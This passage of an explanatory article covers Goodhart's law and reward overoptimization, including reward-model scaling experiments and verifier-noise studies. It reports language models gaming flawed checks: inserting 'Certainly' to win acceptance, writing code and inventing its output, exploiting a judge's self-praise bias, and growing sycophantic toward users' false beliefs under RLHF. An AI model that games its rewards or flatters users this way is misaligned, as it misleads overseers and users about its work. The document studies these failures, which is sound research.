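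If the discrepancy is exponentially distributed, a case with goal g passes a high threshold m with probability exp(−λ(m − g)) = exp(−λm) × exp(λg), where λ sets how quickly large errors become rare. Raising m reduces this probability by the same factor for every g, so the mix of selected cases no longer changes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a weak Goodhart's law because further selection neither helps nor harms.

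A power law has a heavy tail, so very large errors are rare but not negligible. Suppose the probability of an error above t is proportional to t^(−2.5). At a threshold of 2, a case with a goal of 1 is 5.7 times as likely to pass as a case with a goal of 0. At a threshold of 11, it is only 1.3 times as likely, because either case needs a very large error to pass. The expected goal among passing cases falls from 0.64 to 0.52, barely above the 0.5 expected from a random choice. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use the term "strong Goodhart's law" for cases where further selection makes the goal worse. If the goal has a heavier tail than the error, the measure works better as selection becomes stricter.

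A high correlation over all cases is therefore weak evidence that a measure is safe to maximize. In the example with 1,000 actions, predictions and true values have a correlation of 0.89, and choosing the action with the highest prediction still works fairly well because the errors are normal. When errors have heavy tails, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest as a rough guide that even a correlation of 0.99 may not justify selecting fewer than the top 14% of cases.

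They also construct a worse case, in which the discrepancy depends on the goal. The discrepancy still has mean zero and the same variance at every value of the goal, but its tail is heavier when that value is lower. The most extreme measurements then come mostly from cases where the goal's value is very low, so the expected value of the goal among measurements above the threshold falls without limit as the threshold rises.

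Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study dependence in more detail. If goal and discrepancy are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c, and the goal has the larger variance, the expected goal above a high threshold m is approximately

m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

The goal therefore keeps rising whether the covariance is positive or negative. They call this benign, since the correlation among the selected cases still goes to zero. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the factor is 0.80 when c = 0 and 0.71 when c = 0.25. When c = −0.25, the factor is exactly 1, because the measure is then a best guess in Hyslop and Imbens's sense. In that case, the top prediction among 1,000 actions and the expected true value of the chosen action are both 2.81. Best guesses remove the exaggeration, but the analyst still gets less than the 3.24 available because the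 guesses capture only part of the variation in true value.

The second case combines an exponentially distributed goal with a heavy-tailed discrepancy that tends to be large when the goal is small. As the threshold rises, the expected goal falls to zero, its lowest possible value. If the discrepancy were independent of the goal, the expected goal would fall only to its ordinary average. In this example, a lighter tail makes the decline faster, because a large error then requires an even smaller goal. Dependence can therefore make heavy-tailed errors much worse, though other kinds of dependence could have milder effects.

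Karwowski and colleagues tested how often the true reward falls as the pressure to maximize a proxy increases, using thousands of small artificial environments, such as grids that an agent crosses to reach a goal. They calculated the policies directly from a known environment, so neither limited data nor a wrong functional form could cause a decline. The true reward first rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That figure depends on how they generated the environments and proxies, but it shows that a decline is common but not inevitable.

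### The 2022 reward-model experiments

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in language models. Human labels were too expensive for the number of experiments they wanted, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people:

1. The gold model, which had 6 billion parameters, labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. The answer with the higher gold score always won.
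2. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, keeping a tenth of the pairs for testing.
3. They optimized answers for the proxy score, either by reinforcement learning or by generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n.
4. They scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

As optimization increased, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n, the gain in gold score closely followed

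gain = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln(n) − (n − 1)/n. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and disappears at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted results up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores.

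Independent normal noise cannot explain the decline, because under such noise the true value always rises with the prediction. Gao and colleagues attributed the decline mainly to the proxy becoming unreliable on answers unlike those in the training data. The advertising model failed at x = 4 for the same reason.

In these experiments, the "true" reward was a model, and the labels matched it perfectly. The experiments therefore tested the effects of limited data and imperfect proxies, but not the effects of people choosing answers other than the ones they would value most. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work.

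### Separating label error from limited capacity

More recent experiments vary the labels and the model separately. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In some runs, noise made 33.6% of the labels differ from the gold model's ranking. With or without this noise, the best achievable gold score grew roughly in line with √ln(M) at every proxy size, where M is the number of comparisons. The fit was slightly looser with noisy labels, and the researchers suggest that the noise needs more comparisons to average out.

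This growth is very slow, since squaring the number of comparisons raises √ln(M) by only 41%. Their theory treats the answers as independent draws from a normal distribution, and the expected maximum of M such draws grows roughly in proportion to √ln(M).

Random noise still matters when the number of comparisons is fixed. In *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter proxy led to a decline in the gold score late in training when 30% of its labels were flipped, but not when they were clean. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) compares datasets of 10,000 to 80,000 examples, with either none or 25% of the labels flipped. Some declines appeared even with clean labels, and they were worse with flipped labels or fewer examples. We would expect both results if noise mainly reduces the information in the data. By the earlier formula for random slips, a 25%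 flip rate means an engineer needs about four times as many comparisons of closely matched answers.

A cleaner separation is possible when a computer can check the answers, because researchers then don't need a learned reward model. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two language models to add and subtract decimals, and introduced chosen errors into an otherwise perfect verifier. Accepting a random 20% of wrong answers, or rejecting a random 50% of right ones, slowed learning but hardly changed the final performance. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), this is because random errors multiply the training signal by 1 − a0 − a1, where a0 and a1 are the rates of the two kinds of error. Misclassification at constant rates shrinks a regression slope by the same factor. A model can learn to trigger errors that depend on how it writes its answer,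 which it cannot do with random errors.

Systematic acceptance of wrong answers had very different effects:

- When the verifier accepted every answer containing the word "Certainly", the models learned to include the word, and their accuracy stopped improving too early.
- When the trigger was "python", accuracy collapsed to almost zero. The models wrote code instead of doing the arithmetic, then made up its output.
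- When the verifier accepted answers close to the right one, accuracy also leveled off too early. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer produced fewer errors at the start but worse results.

The verifier's initial error rate therefore did not predict the outcome. Using a correct verifier once every ten steps largely fixed the cases in which accuracy had leveled off, but preventing the collapse required a correct verifier every second step. Systematically rejecting right answers usually only delayed learning, because the models learned to avoid whatever triggered the rejections.

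*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that performance fell measurably even when only 20% to 30% of the training data were wrong. If a question has a wrong reference answer, training rewards the same mistake every time the model attempts it. More attempts do not average out the error, so it acts as a bias for that question even if the affected questions were chosen at random. The result therefore does not necessarily contradict the finding that random errors only slow learning.

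Bias can also come from people's preferences. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze an ideal case with unlimited comparisons and a reward function that can take any form. The optimized model gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(βr), where r is the reward and β is the strength of optimization. Suppose half of a model's answers agree with a user's false belief, and that agreeing answers have rewards 0.5 higher but are otherwise similar. Optimization then multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.5β):

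| Strength of optimization, β | Share of answers that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 62% |
| 4 | 88% |
| 8 | 98% |

If raters prefer the agreeing answer in 62% of otherwise equal comparisons, the Bradley–Terry formula gives it a reward 0.5 higher than the other answer. Strong optimization for this reward then produces the agreeing answer almost every time, and neither more data nor a larger reward model would prevent this.

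Shapira and colleagues then used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many prompts containing a mistaken belief. For 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. Best-of-n selection made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. The test does not show how much of the reward gap came from raters' preferences, because the models' limited data and capacity could also have contributed.

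A bias in a proxy does no harm if it is never discovered during optimization. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers added one known bias at a time to an automated judge. Language models learned to exploit a bias toward self-praise on both datasets, but they never exploited a bias toward a certain tone on one dataset or a bias toward a certain format on the other. The researchers think the tone and format were too rare in the models' answers to be discovered during training.

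This also makes biases hard to remove one by one. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), researchers retrained a reward model on examples of the exploits they had found. Optimization against the retrained model still raised its score, mostly through different exploits, while real quality declined.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that averaging several judges reduces only the errors they do not share. In the example with 1,000 actions, averaging five judges with independent biases raises the expected true value of the chosen action from 2.90 to 3.16. If all five have the same bias, the value stays at 2.90.

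### Errors that responses create

In the example with 1,000 actions, each action's bias existed before the analyst chose, and the choice determined only which bias applied. Sometimes the bias itself changes because people or systems respond to the measure. Karwowski and colleagues give the example of exam scores, which may track knowledge well until students have a strong enough incentive to cheat. The same score then indicates less knowledge than before.

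Suppose a health system gives extra care to patients whose annual spending exceeds $30,000, and spending has so far been a good guide to illness. Once clinics know the rule, some of them order $5,000 of unnecessary tests for patients who would otherwise have cost $26,000. These patients now get extra care that equally ill patients at other clinics do not. The old records predate this bias, so a validation sample drawn from them cannot correct it. The health system needs trusted measurements of illness from after the rule took effect, and may need new ones whenever clinics change their behavior.

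An AI system could also manipulate the measure used to evaluate it. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this deliberately, and warned that their formulas might fail for more capable models.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a milder response, in which a recommendation algorithm gradually changes what its users want. Each item is a number, and users are most satisfied by items close to their current preference, which drifts toward the items they have already seen. The designers choose an algorithm by testing candidates on simulated users, who start with the same preference as the actual users but whose preference drifts less easily.

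Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the correlation between simulated and actual satisfaction was 0.8. The algorithm with the best simulated score, 61,099, had an actual score of only 986, while another candidate had an actual score of 56,539. Perfect data on what users wanted before the launch would not have prevented the mistake, because the designers were wrong about how users would change afterward.
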